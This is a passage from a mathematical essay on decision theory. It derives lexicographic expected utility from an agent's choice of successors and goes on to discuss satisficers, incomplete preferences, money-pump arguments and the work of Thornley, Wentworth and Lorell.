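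One way to avoid the contradiction is to define an action more narrowly, as a pattern of signals to the muscles. Climbing the mountain is then an outcome, and a hard one to achieve, since most patterns would leave the climber lying on the ground. This works for the mountaineer but not for a dancer, or for a passenger who wants to stretch her legs after a long flight, because they may care about the movements themselves. Their outcomes would have to include their actions, and the contradiction would return.

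The redescribed mother has the same problem, because some scenario would have to contain an action that is certain to lead to "daughter gets it after a fair toss", and a toss that the daughter is certain to win isn't fair. A founder who wants her own child to run the firm is another exception. For her, the same profit under a different leader is a different outcome, so the two setups in the proof of Lemma 1 no longer offer her the same list.

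In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz (2022) raises this problem for dynamic arguments in general. If outcomes specify everything an agent cares about, many of the lotteries the arguments need may make no sense, and the agent needn't have preferences about them. The arguments also use decision trees in which the same outcome appears in several places, which may be impossible if the agent cares about which choices led to the outcome.

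Schwarz sketches a repair. The agent in Newcomb's problem is stipulated to care only about money, and philosophers reject a decision rule for everyone if it fails for this agent. We could test rules for choice under risk in the same way, since any lottery over sums of money is possible. If only expected utility maximisation passed the test for an agent who cares only about money, the correct general rule would have to agree with it in that case, and the simplest such rule is to maximise expected utility. Schwarz had in mind arguments in which the agent stands to lose money, but the succession argument could replace them.

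The repair supports the theorem for an agent who cares only about a sum of money. Extending the theorem to everyone else relies on an appeal to simplicity, which is weak evidence against the mother's preferences. She departs from expected utility because she cares how the outcome comes about, a concern that the agent who cares only about money doesn't have.

### Do unstable agents become stable?

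The theorem doesn't explain why agents should be reflectively stable, even if they care only about results. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* offers a brief motivation, which is that an organisation can keep behaving the same way only if its leaders choose successors who behave like them. This suggests a process of selection, in which unstable agents keep changing until they happen to become stable.

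*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from arguments of this kind. Outside AI safety, they usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy some condition, while within AI safety they conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Selection could support only the second conclusion, and even that requires assumptions that the theorem doesn't supply.

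An agent that always takes the first action on a list and one that always takes the last can appoint each other for ever without becoming stable. This happens if every list of candidates begins with the last-taker and ends with the first-taker. If the order is reversed, each appoints its own kind, so neither ever changes. Both are still unstable by definition, because the definition covers every possible setup, including the one in which they alternate.

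Selection works better if appointments are partly random. Suppose each unstable leader tosses a coin between two candidates, one of whom is stable. The chance that no stable candidate has taken over after ten successions is 1 in 1,024. For the process to end once a stable leader takes over, later lists must always contain a valid successor. The scenarios must also include the appointment of the next leader. Otherwise a stable leader could hand over to someone who runs the organisation identically but would choose a very different heir. Even then, selection of this kind doesn't favour any particular values, so an agent that always minimises the chance of an apple is as stable as one that always maximises it.

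People rarely appoint their own successors, and the essay acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain why people behave as they do. It tentatively suggests that thinking may involve a similar choice. A person settles on a plan, observes something she couldn't have known beforehand, and then acts on both. Choosing the plan is a little like choosing who will act. If this comparison holds, an agent would face succession setups all the time.

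The essay also lists reasons to doubt the comparison. People don't survey all the possible consequences of a thought before having it, and they can enjoy some thoughts for their own sake. They have to think to work out what their options might lead to, rather than receiving ready-made lotteries. Thinking also improves their predictions, so it may not be very useful to treat the probability of each observation as independent of what they were thinking, as a succession setup does.

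## From free directions to a utility function

By Lemma 1, opposite directions can't both be free for a reflectively stable consequentialist, even in different scenarios. With three outcomes, this doesn't rule out cyclic choices. For example, an agent might choose an apple over a banana, a banana over a citrus fruit, and a citrus fruit over an apple. Its free directions run from apple to banana, from banana to citrus and from citrus to apple, and no two of these are opposites. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses four more lemmas to exclude such agents and describe those that remain.

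### The moves an agent turns down

Let D be the set of all non-zero moves, across every possible scenario, from the lottery the agent reaches to another it could have reached instead. Each move is a vector whose entries sum to zero. For example, an agent that takes an apple when it could have had a banana contributes (−1, 1, 0), which replaces a certain apple with a certain banana. If D contains a move, it also contains every shorter move in the same direction, because the agent could have gone part of the way by randomising.

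Let −D be the set of the same moves in reverse. By Lemma 1, D and −D have no members in common.

Lemma 2 states that D is convex. To prove it, take any two moves in D, say d from scenario 1 and e from scenario 2, and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Then build this succession setup:

```
                   scenario 1      scenario 2
                   (chance p)      (chance 1 − p)   overall
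valid successor    L1              L2               pL1 + (1 − p)L2
rival              L1 + d          L2 + e           the same, plus pd + (1 − p)e
```

A stable leader ends up with the valid successor's lottery, although it could have had the rival's. The difference between the two lotteries is pd + (1 − p)e. This is not zero, because d and e would then point in opposite directions, contradicting Lemma 1. Choosing a successor is itself a scenario, so the difference belongs to D. Varying p gives every point on the segment between d and e, so D contains the whole segment.

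This is enough to rule out the agent whose choices form a cycle. Suppose its successor is equally likely to choose between apple and banana or between banana and citrus. A valid successor gives an even chance of apple or banana, and a rival that makes the opposite choice in both cases gives an even chance of banana or citrus. If the agent is stable, it reaches the first lottery, so the direction from apple to citrus is free. But the agent takes citrus over apple, so the direction from citrus to apple is also free. That contradicts Lemma 1, so the agent isn't stable.

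### One hyperplane for every scenario

A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space. According to the hyperplane separation theorem, if two non-empty convex sets in a finite-dimensional space share no points, some hyperplane has one set on each side. Either set may have points on the hyperplane.

When there is a gap between the sets, they are separated by the hyperplane that cuts the segment joining their closest points in half at right angles. If some point of one set lay on the wrong side, we could move straight towards it from that set's closest point. We would stay inside the set by convexity, but we would at first get nearer to the other set's closest point, which is impossible. Sets that touch without overlapping, as D and −D nearly do at zero, need a further step that approximates them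 from the inside.

The entries of every move sum to zero, so the moves live in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of outcomes. With three fruits it is a plane, and the hyperplane is a line. Let u be a vector in this space at right angles to the hyperplane and pointing away from D. Write u · d for the sum we get by multiplying each entry of u by the matching entry of d. The separation theorem then provides a number c such that:

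```
u · d ≤ c   for every d in D
u · d ≥ c   for every d in −D
```

Both sets contain moves as short as we like, so u · d gets as close to zero as we like in each. The first line then implies c ≥ 0 and the second implies c ≤ 0, so c = 0 and the hyperplane passes through the origin.

So no move available to the agent would increase u · L, where L is the lottery it reaches. But u · L is each outcome's probability multiplied by its entry in u, summed over all outcomes, which is how we calculate expected utility. The entries of u are therefore utilities, and the agent reaches a lottery with the highest expected utility in every scenario. The proof works without assuming that the agent has a utility function or any preferences.

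Within one scenario, we can place a supporting hyperplane perpendicular to u, which touches the set of reachable lotteries at the one the agent reaches. A corner of the set usually has many supporting hyperplanes, just as a ruler can rest against the corner of a table at many angles without crossing the top, so one choice is compatible with many utility functions. If we know that an agent's utilities are 1 for an apple and 0 for a citrus fruit, and it takes a banana over a 50/50 lottery between the two, we learn only that the banana's utility is at least 0.5. The vector u has to fit the agent's choices in every scenario at once.

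By Lemma 3, only one direction fits. Suppose two different vectors of length one, u and v, both fit. Let M be the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely, and consider a scenario in which the agent can reach M + ku, M + kv and the lotteries between them, where k is small enough to keep every probability positive. Since u and v differ, u · v is less than 1, while u · u is 1. Since u fits, the agent therefore has to reach M + ku. By the same reasoning with v, it has to reach M + kv. It can't reach both, so u and v can't both fit.

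*Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, uses the same geometry to derive probabilities for an agent that doesn't know which of several worlds is the actual one. Suppose there are two worlds, A and B, and the agent can follow a rule worth 2 in either, a rule worth 1 in A and 10 in B, or a rule worth 10 in A and 1 in B. Tossing a coin between the last two is worth 5.5 on average in each world, so the agent shouldn't follow the first rule. If nothing available improves on a rule in this way, a hyperplane separates what the agent can achieve from what would be an improvement. The vector perpendicular to it, scaled so that its entries sum to one, gives each world a probability, and no other rule has a higher expected value under those probabilities. But the payoffs are taken as given in this argument, and several hyperplanes may fit.

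### Why a direction is unique and a utility function isn't

Many utility functions correspond to the same direction. Take the fruit utilities 1, 0.75 and 0 from the first section. Subtracting their average from each makes them sum to zero without changing any choice, and scaling the result to length one gives about (0.57, 0.23, −0.79). The utilities 120, 95 and 20 lead to the same vector.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* accepts that comparing or combining agents' utilities requires a separate theory of how to do it. People sometimes argue that we can't compare two agents' utilities because the zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary. The essay answers that the arbitrariness comes from writing a direction as a list of numbers, but this helps little with the comparison. Giving every agent a vector of length one is also a convention, and it doesn't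 determine whether one person's apple matters more than another's.

Requiring a direction means we can't explain away arbitrary behaviour by saying that the agent values all outcomes equally and so can't make a mistake. Subtracting the average from equal utilities leaves a list of zeros, which has no direction. An agent that is indifferent to everything is therefore not reflectively stable, whatever it does.

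### Breaking ties

Maximising u · L doesn't always determine what the agent does, because two lotteries can have the same expected utility. The moves between them lie on the hyperplane.

Lemma 4 repeats the argument within the hyperplane. The members of D that lie on the hyperplane form a convex set, because a segment between two points on a hyperplane stays on it. This set doesn't overlap with the set of its reversals, so the separation theorem applies again. It gives a second direction at right angles to the first, and among the lotteries that tie on the first, the agent reaches one that does best on the second. If ties remain, we repeat the step among the moves at right angles to both. Each round removes one dimension until only a line is left, where Lemma 1 determines which of the two directions to use. The agent therefore has a fixed series of directions, one fewer than the number of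 outcomes, and ranks lotteries by lexicographic expected utility.

An agent that puts survival before money needs all of them. Suppose it will end up with £10, £5 or nothing, or dead. Before we scale them to length one, its directions could be:

| | £10 | £5 | nothing | dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The lotteries over these four outcomes form a tetrahedron. By the first direction, every point on the face with no risk of death is equally good. The second direction ranks the points on that face by expected money, so if every lottery is available, the agent takes the certain £10. If the choice is instead between a certain £5 and an even chance of £10 or nothing, the two are equal by the second direction, and the agent takes the gamble because the third ranks it higher.

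### A banana or a coin toss

Three outcomes are enough to show how tie-breaking affects continuity. Let the apple (A) have utility 1, the banana (B) 0.5 and the citrus fruit (C) 0. The first direction is (1, 0, −1)/√2. Only one line in the plane of moves is perpendicular to this direction, so the tie-breaker is either (1, −2, 1)/√6 or its reverse. Suppose it is the former. Because the three probabilities sum to one, this tie-breaker always ranks the lottery with the smaller chance of a banana higher.

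| Lottery | A | B | C | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Banana for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | −0.82 |
| Slightly worse toss | 49% | 0% | 51% | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Citrus for certain | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.71 | 0.41 |

The banana and the coin toss tie on the first score, but the toss has a higher second score. The agent therefore ranks the toss above the banana, and the banana above the citrus fruit. Continuity requires some mixture of the toss and the citrus fruit to be exactly as good as the banana. If the mixture adds no chance of citrus, it is just the toss, which is better than the banana. Any added chance, however small, lowers the mixture's first score below zero and makes it worse than the banana. No mixture is exactly as good as the banana, so continuity fails.

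Continuity fails here even though only a piece of fruit is at stake. The usual objections to it involve something dreadful, such as a gamble with one's life. In this case it fails because the agent prefers the toss only by its second standard, and no advantage on that standard can make up for any loss on the first.

Continuity fails in the same way whenever there are three or more outcomes. The space of moves then has at least two dimensions, so some different lotteries tie on the first direction. A stable agent must still rank one above the other, since it can reach only corners. Let L be the one it ranks higher and M the other, and let N be a lottery with a lower first score than both. L is better than M, but mixing any amount of N into L gives a lottery worse than M, so no mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. With only two outcomes, there is only one direction, so different lotteries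 never tie and continuity holds.

### Do such agents appoint their own kind?

Lemmas 1 to 4 describe what a reflectively stable consequentialist would have to be like, but they don't show that one exists. Lemma 5 proves that every agent with a full series of tie-breaking directions is stable:

1. A leader that appoints at random gets the same lottery as it would from a single candidate who randomises over the others' actions. It is therefore enough to compare a valid successor with one rival at a time.
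2. In every scenario, the valid successor reaches a lottery whose first expected utility is at least as high as the rival's.
3. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of its parts, so the valid successor's overall lottery also does at least as well on the first direction. If the rival falls short in any scenario that has a positive probability, the valid successor does strictly better overall.
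4. If the two are equal in all those scenarios, the second direction decides in the same way, then the third, and so on.
5. If they tie on every direction, they offer the same overall lottery, because there are as many directions as dimensions.

The leader therefore always ends up with the valid successor's lottery. Suppose the fruit agent's successor is equally likely to face a choice between the banana and the coin toss or between the apple and the citrus fruit. A valid successor takes the toss in the first case and the apple in the second, which gives a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of a citrus fruit. A rival that takes the banana in the first case and the apple in the second gives an even chance of each. Both lotteries have a first score of 0.35, but the valid successor's has a second score of 0.41 and the rival's has −0.20, so the agent appoints the valid successor.

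### Why an ordinary maximiser fails the test

Textbook maximisers of expected utility don't have a fixed series of tie-breakers. Suppose an agent has the fruit utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and takes whichever of two equally good lotteries is listed first. It takes the banana from the list "banana, toss" and the toss from the list "toss, banana". In the first case it could have moved from banana to toss, and in the second from toss to banana, which Lemma 1 forbids.

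Suppose the agent's successor will face "banana, toss" with probability one half, and will otherwise get a banana whatever it does. The first candidate would take the toss, so appointing it gives an even chance of the toss or a banana. The second candidate would take the banana, as the agent would, so appointing it guarantees a banana. The agent's utilities for the two overall lotteries are equal, so it takes the first candidate on the list and appoints a successor unlike itself.

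The agent loses nothing by this, since both appointments are worth 0.5. Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16 allows this kind of change because it requires later policies to do as well as the original, but not to break ties in the same way. The succession argument uses a stricter definition of stability. Relaxing it to require only that a stable leader obtain a result as good as a valid successor's would presuppose a ranking of lotteries, which the argument's theorem is meant to derive. Without such a ranking, a definition that mentions only behaviour can't distinguish a harmless difference from a serious one.

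The strictness makes little difference to most decisions, because two lotteries picked at random almost never have exactly the same expected utility. An ordinary maximiser and a stable agent with the same first direction will therefore nearly always make the same choice.

Tossing a coin to break ties doesn't help, since the agent would then reach a lottery between the two. In *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) study a more general kind of randomness, in which an agent draws a new utility function for each choice and maximises it. One of the four conditions that characterise such agents is that they choose only corners of the set of available lotteries. Unlike the corner rule for stable agents, this condition applies to each draw separately. Suppose the agent favours apples in half of its draws and citrus fruit in the other half. Offered one of each, it chooses a corner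 every time, but overall it reaches an even lottery between the two fruits, which isn't a corner. A consequentialist whose values fluctuate in this way is therefore not reflectively stable.

Random values can, however, preserve a kind of continuity that fixed values can't. In *Supplement to “Random Expected Utility”* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent's choices cannot vary continuously with the options if it has a positive probability of drawing a utility function that leads to ties, leaving aside complete indifference. Their argument also applies to the fruit agent. If it is offered the banana, the coin toss, and a third lottery with a 26% chance of an apple, 50% of a banana and 24% of a citrus fruit, it takes the third, which is worth 0.51 while the others are worth 0.5. As the chances of apple and citrus move toward 25% each, the agent keeps taking the third lottery until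 they are exactly equal. The third lottery then lies halfway between the other two, so the agent can no longer choose it and jumps to one of the other two. An agent with an ordinary probability distribution over utility functions avoids such jumps if ties have probability zero.

### The same ordering by Hammond's route

Hammond's three conditions on behaviour in decision trees imply nearly the same result, an ordering that satisfies independence but need not be continuous. Hammond's example of a discontinuous ordering is an agent that maximises the chance of one outcome and breaks ties by maximising the chance of a second. With three outcomes, this agent is also stable in the succession model. Its directions are (2, −1, −1)/√6 and (0, 1, −1)/√2, and it is never indifferent between two different lotteries.

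The two results treat ties differently. Hammond's behaviour norm can permit several moves at once, so it allows for an ordinary maximiser that is indifferent between the banana and the coin toss, and even for an agent that accepts everything. The succession model requires the agent to reach a single lottery, so its stable agents correspond to Hammond's orderings without ties. With three or more outcomes, none of these orderings satisfies the continuity condition that Hammond adds to obtain ordinary expected utility.

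This conflict is smaller than it sounds, because a norm describes which moves are acceptable, while the succession model describes what an agent does. If an agent follows one of Hammond's continuous norms and breaks ties with a fixed series of further utility functions, all its moves are acceptable under the norm and it is reflectively stable.

Hammond later developed a different lexicographic theory to deal with events of probability zero. The original argument leaves such events out of decision trees, but game theorists need them because testing whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium involves asking how players would respond to a deviation that should never happen. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond gives these events an infinitesimal probability ε, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. The agent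 first compares the ordinary parts of two expected utilities and considers multiples of ε only if the ordinary parts are equal.

In the succession model, a stable leader can appoint someone who would act terribly in a scenario with zero probability, because the overall lottery stays the same. Infinitesimal probabilities would prevent this. If the scenario had infinitesimal probability ε and the candidate did 5 units worse there than a valid successor, appointing the candidate would have an expected utility 5ε lower, and the leader would reject them. But Hammond's theory uses the same utility function at every level, so the banana and the coin toss would remain exactly tied, and the agent would still need a separate tie-breaker to be stable in the sense of the theorem.

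### An older theorem about ordered spaces

Most of the result follows from Lemmas 1 and 2. For any two different lotteries, consider a scenario in which every action leads to one or the other. By the corner rule, a stable agent reaches one of them, so the move from that lottery to the other is in D. Every direction or its reverse is therefore free somewhere, but not both. By Lemma 2, combining two free directions gives another free direction.

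This makes the space of moves an *ordered vector space*, meaning that we can rank any two vectors, and the ranking doesn't change if we add the same vector to both or multiply both by the same positive number. Hausner and Wendel (1952) proved in *Ordered vector spaces* that all such orderings are lexicographic, and Hausner used the idea in 1954 for a theory of multidimensional utility. Lemmas 3 and 4 prove the same result in finitely many dimensions with a more elementary argument. The succession argument is new in that it derives the ordering from a leader's choice of successor.

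*Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) extends Hausner and Wendel's theorem from vector spaces to arbitrary convex sets, such as sets of lotteries. It shows that a ranking is lexicographic in this sense if and only if it is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. A single utility function is enough exactly when the ranking is also continuous.

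McCarthy and colleagues and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* both find the levels of the hierarchy by comparing gaps between lotteries. One gap is infinitely larger than another if even the smallest chance of gaining it outweighs a near certainty of gaining the other. For the fruit agent, the gap between the apple and the citrus fruit is infinitely larger than the gap between the coin toss and the banana. If it must choose between a one-in-a-million chance of an apple and otherwise a banana, and a one-in-a-million chance of a citrus fruit and otherwise the coin toss, it takes the first. It does so although the second option would almost always give it the coin toss, which it prefers to a banana. By McCarthy and colleagues' definitions, this agent has two levels and needs two utility functions.

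Their uniqueness theorem also shows that we can add any multiple of an earlier utility function to a later one without changing the ranking, because the later function matters only when the earlier ones are tied. Adding 10 times (1, 0, −1) to the fruit agent's tie-breaker (1, −2, 1) gives (11, −2, −9). The agent behaves exactly as before, even though the new numbers look like a strong liking for apples. The directions in the succession theorem are unique only because the theorem requires them to be at right angles to each other. We therefore can't read much into the numbers in an agent's second or third utility function.

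### Infinitely many outcomes

The succession theorem assumes that the set of outcomes is finite, because the separation theorem can fail in infinitely many dimensions. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't cover infinite ethics. According to the essay, one advantage of directions is that they don't tempt people to imagine unbounded or infinite utilities, which lead to paradoxes. But this advantage comes partly from the assumption that the set of outcomes is finite, since some outcome in a finite set must have the highest utility.

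Suppose instead that there are infinitely many outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that each lottery involves only finitely many of them. An agent compares two lotteries by finding the highest-numbered outcome whose probability differs between them, and chooses the lottery that makes that outcome more likely. It would give up a guaranteed outcome 7 for a one-in-a-billion chance of outcome 8 and outcome 1 otherwise.

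This agent is reflectively stable. Any rival that differs from a valid successor does worse by the agent's ranking in some scenario and never does better, and averaging over scenarios preserves this, as in Lemma 5. But nothing can serve as the agent's first utility function. Such a function would have to rate outcome 7 at least as high as outcome 1, and rate a gamble between outcomes 8 and 1 at least as high as outcome 7, however small the chance of outcome 8. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the gamble's utility approaches that of outcome 1, so outcomes 1 and 7 must have the same utility. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, because there is always a higher one. The function would then be constant and couldn't rank anything.

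McCarthy and colleagues' theorem still covers this agent, because their lexicographic hierarchies needn't have a first level. Any two of its lotteries differ in only finitely many probabilities, so there is always a highest-numbered difference, which decides the agent's preference. So if the set of outcomes is infinite, a stable agent can rank every pair of lotteries even though no utility function takes priority over all the others.

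## An agent content with good enough, and an agent with gaps in its preferences

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose its threshold is 50 and it has to appoint a successor. A satisficing successor would stop at the first acceptable option, which the agent expects to be worth 55. A maximising successor would find the best option, worth 90. Both candidates clear the threshold, so the agent may appoint either. In Arbital's terms, the agent is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

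The change is hard to reverse, because a maximiser with the same two candidates would appoint the one worth 90. A line of satisficers that keeps coming across maximisers will probably appoint one eventually.

A satisficer can count on approving of another satisficer as its successor only if every scenario offers something worth at least 50. Suppose the successor is equally likely to face the options above or a bad year in which nobody can get more than 30. Another satisficer is then worth 42.5 on average and a maximiser 60. Only the maximiser meets the threshold of 50, so the satisficer has to appoint the maximiser.

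A satisficer can rank any two options, but it ignores differences above its threshold. Other agents have no ranking to ignore.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent found them equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. The completeness condition rules out such gaps, although von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be more realistic to allow them.

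In 1962 Aumann showed that an agent with gaps in its preferences can have a utility function that agrees with all the preferences it has. But this function also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so we can't tell from it where the gaps are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. If the agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M.

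Suppose the set contains two utility functions. Both assign 1 to an apple and 0 to a citrus fruit, but one assigns 0.2 to a banana and the other 0.8. An n% ticket gives an n% chance of an apple and otherwise a citrus fruit. A 50% ticket is worth 0.5 under both functions, which is more than the banana under one and less under the other, so the agent can't rank the ticket against the banana. A 60% ticket is better than a 50% ticket under both functions, but the agent can't rank it against the banana either. The agent prefers the banana to any ticket of 20% or less, and it prefers any ticket of 80% or more to the banana.

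We can draw these preferences in the plane of moves from the previous section. A move is an improvement if it raises at least one function and lowers neither. Adding two improvements, or lengthening one, gives another improvement, so the improvements form a convex cone, which here is a wedge with its tip at zero. Its edges are the swap of a 20% ticket for a banana, (−0.2, 1, −0.8), and the swap of a banana for an 80% ticket, (0.8, −1, 0.2). The wedge covers about 142 degrees, and the opposite wedge contains the moves that make things worse. Between them lie two gaps of about 38 degrees each, and swapping the banana for a 50% ticket falls in one of them.

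All the utility functions under which no improvement is a loss also form a cone, called the *dual cone*. Once the zero and unit are fixed, these are the functions that assign the banana a value from 0.2 to 0.8. Their directions span 38 degrees, the same angle as each gap. If the agent comes to rank more pairs, the wedge of improvements widens and the dual cone narrows. Once the agent can rank everything, the wedge is half the plane and the dual cone is a single direction.

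In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) propose measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are and show how greater incompleteness appears in the functions that represent those preferences. In the fruit example, an agent whose banana utilities ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6 would have much narrower gaps.

### Filling the gaps one at a time

The fruit agent still has to do something when someone offers it a banana or a 50% ticket. If it tosses a coin, it breaks the rule that a reflectively stable consequentialist reaches only corners. Suppose it instead has fixed habits. It takes the banana over a 50% ticket, but takes a 30% ticket over the banana. Its preferences permit both choices. Now let it appoint a successor who is equally likely to face either one:

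| Successor | Banana or 50% ticket | Banana or 30% ticket | Apple | Banana | Citrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid successor | banana | ticket | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Rival | ticket | banana | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The rival offers a higher chance of an apple and a lower chance of a citrus fruit. Its expected utility is 0.1 higher under both utility functions, so a leader that follows its own preferences appoints the rival and is unstable.

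To be stable, the agent needs a single cut-off. It might choose every ticket above 50% over the banana and the banana over every ticket below 50%, with a fixed rule for exactly 50%. Choosing a cut-off means picking one utility function from the dual cone, in this case the one that values a banana at 0.5. The leader's theorem shows that any consequentialist with gaps must also pick one utility function to be stable, however many outcomes there are.

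An ordinary maximiser loses no utility by breaking ties inconsistently, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can make two individually permissible choices that together lead to a result it considers worse.

### A contract between two people sharing a pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. It withdraws Wentworth's claim from four years earlier that such an agent needn't be making any mistake.

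In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer one topping to another only if both do, just as the fruit agent has a preference only if its two utility functions agree.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. The pair would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

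Whether both gain depends on the offers they get. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and that on 80 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses his favourite topping too often. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. Here, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter:

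| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| Randomised contract (expected) | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

The expected number of anchovy evenings stays the same, and 20 evenings of mushroom become evenings of pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. The agent can randomly add a preference for the third option over the worse one, and a preference for the better one over the third. The first addition makes the third option more frequent and the second makes it less frequent, so the agent can set the probabilities of the two additions to leave its frequency unchanged. Overall, the agent then gets the better option more often and the worse one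 less often. They also show that a utility function can represent the preferences of any agent with no such trio of options. They conclude that only utility maximisers have nothing to gain from a contract of this kind.

They also list weaknesses in the argument. John and David must agree about how likely each offer is. The two also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd for a single agent. This makes more sense if someone else, such as a designer, sets the agent's preferences in advance, or if evolution or a training process shapes them.

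### Remembering what one has declined

Thornley's essay, published earlier the same year, replies to a money pump for completeness that Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the fruit agent has a 60% ticket. It can swap the ticket for a banana, then the banana for a 50% ticket. Its preferences permit each swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with a worse ticket than it started with. This case is important because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

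Thornley answers that the agent's preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it keeps the banana after giving up the 60% ticket.

This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if they are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, and the rule excludes B because it is worse than A, even though the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so the agent gave up A for a choice between two worse options, which it wouldn't have done if it had looked ahead.

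The offers can also come in the reverse order. If the agent starts with a 50% ticket, it can swap it for a banana and then get a 60% ticket. An agent that accepts only definite improvements, as John and David do, never makes the first swap. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that an agent that looks ahead will make that swap, so it doesn't need a contract to complete its preferences. An agent that can't look ahead doesn't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer who knows what offers are coming may still have a reason to change the agent's preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument fits this case best.

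Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results about a similar rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and rejects any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never ends up with a result it could have foreseen to be worse than another available one. This holds for sophisticated choosers in general, and for naive ones if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

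### Why the rule falls outside the theorem

These results don't contradict the leader's theorem, because an agent that remembers what it declined isn't consequentialist in the theorem's sense. Suppose it has to choose between a banana and a 50% ticket. It must keep the banana if it gave up a 60% ticket to get it, but it may take the 50% ticket if it had the banana from the start. The available lotteries are the same in both cases, but the agent's choice depends on what it gave up earlier, so a deputy who took over would have to ask what the agent had turned down. Hammond's requirement of consistency in subtrees excludes the agent's rule for the same reason.

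Planning ahead also avoids the loss in the succession example without a single cut-off. The agent may plan to take the banana over a 50% ticket as long as it also plans to take it over a 30% ticket. Its choice in one scenario then depends on what it would have done in the other.

This resembles McClennen's resolute choice but demands less of the agent. The agent with gaps uses its memory only to choose between options it can't rank, so it never has to overrule a preference the way the resolute agent does with the poor urn.

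*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) cites a rule of this kind to show that an agent can avoid sure losses without having preferences about every state of the world. The essay also notes that a utility function can cover an agent's whole history, including its actions. One could then treat "banana after declining a 60% ticket" as a separate outcome, which would make the memory rule a form of utility maximisation. But the leader's theorem requires every action to be able to lead to every outcome, and an action can't lead to that outcome if the agent never declined such a ticket.

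### When the next offer is uncertain

Wentworth objects that the agent has to know in advance which trades will be available. Suppose it has a 50% ticket and can swap it for a banana, but there is only an even chance that someone will then offer it a 60% ticket for the banana. Thornley replies that the agent can treat each plan as a lottery and compare the lotteries:

| Plan | Value if a banana is worth 0.2 | Value if a banana is worth 0.8 |
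|---|---|---|
| Keep the 50% ticket | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swap, then keep the banana | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Swap, then take the 60% ticket if offered | 0.40 | 0.70 |

None of these plans is better than another by both functions, so the agent may follow any of them.

Another participant in the discussion objects that the agent shouldn't keep the 50% ticket, because the third plan gives it a better ticket half the time and otherwise a banana, which isn't worse. Thornley rejects the principle behind this objection because it would give the agent cyclic preferences. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine a more familiar principle, stochastic dominance. In its usual form, it favours one gamble over another if, for every outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance.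 With the two tickets and the banana as outcomes, the third plan doesn't meet this condition. Keeping the 50% ticket gives a 100% chance of something at least as good as that ticket, but the third plan gives only a 50% chance, because the banana is neither worse than the ticket nor at least as good.

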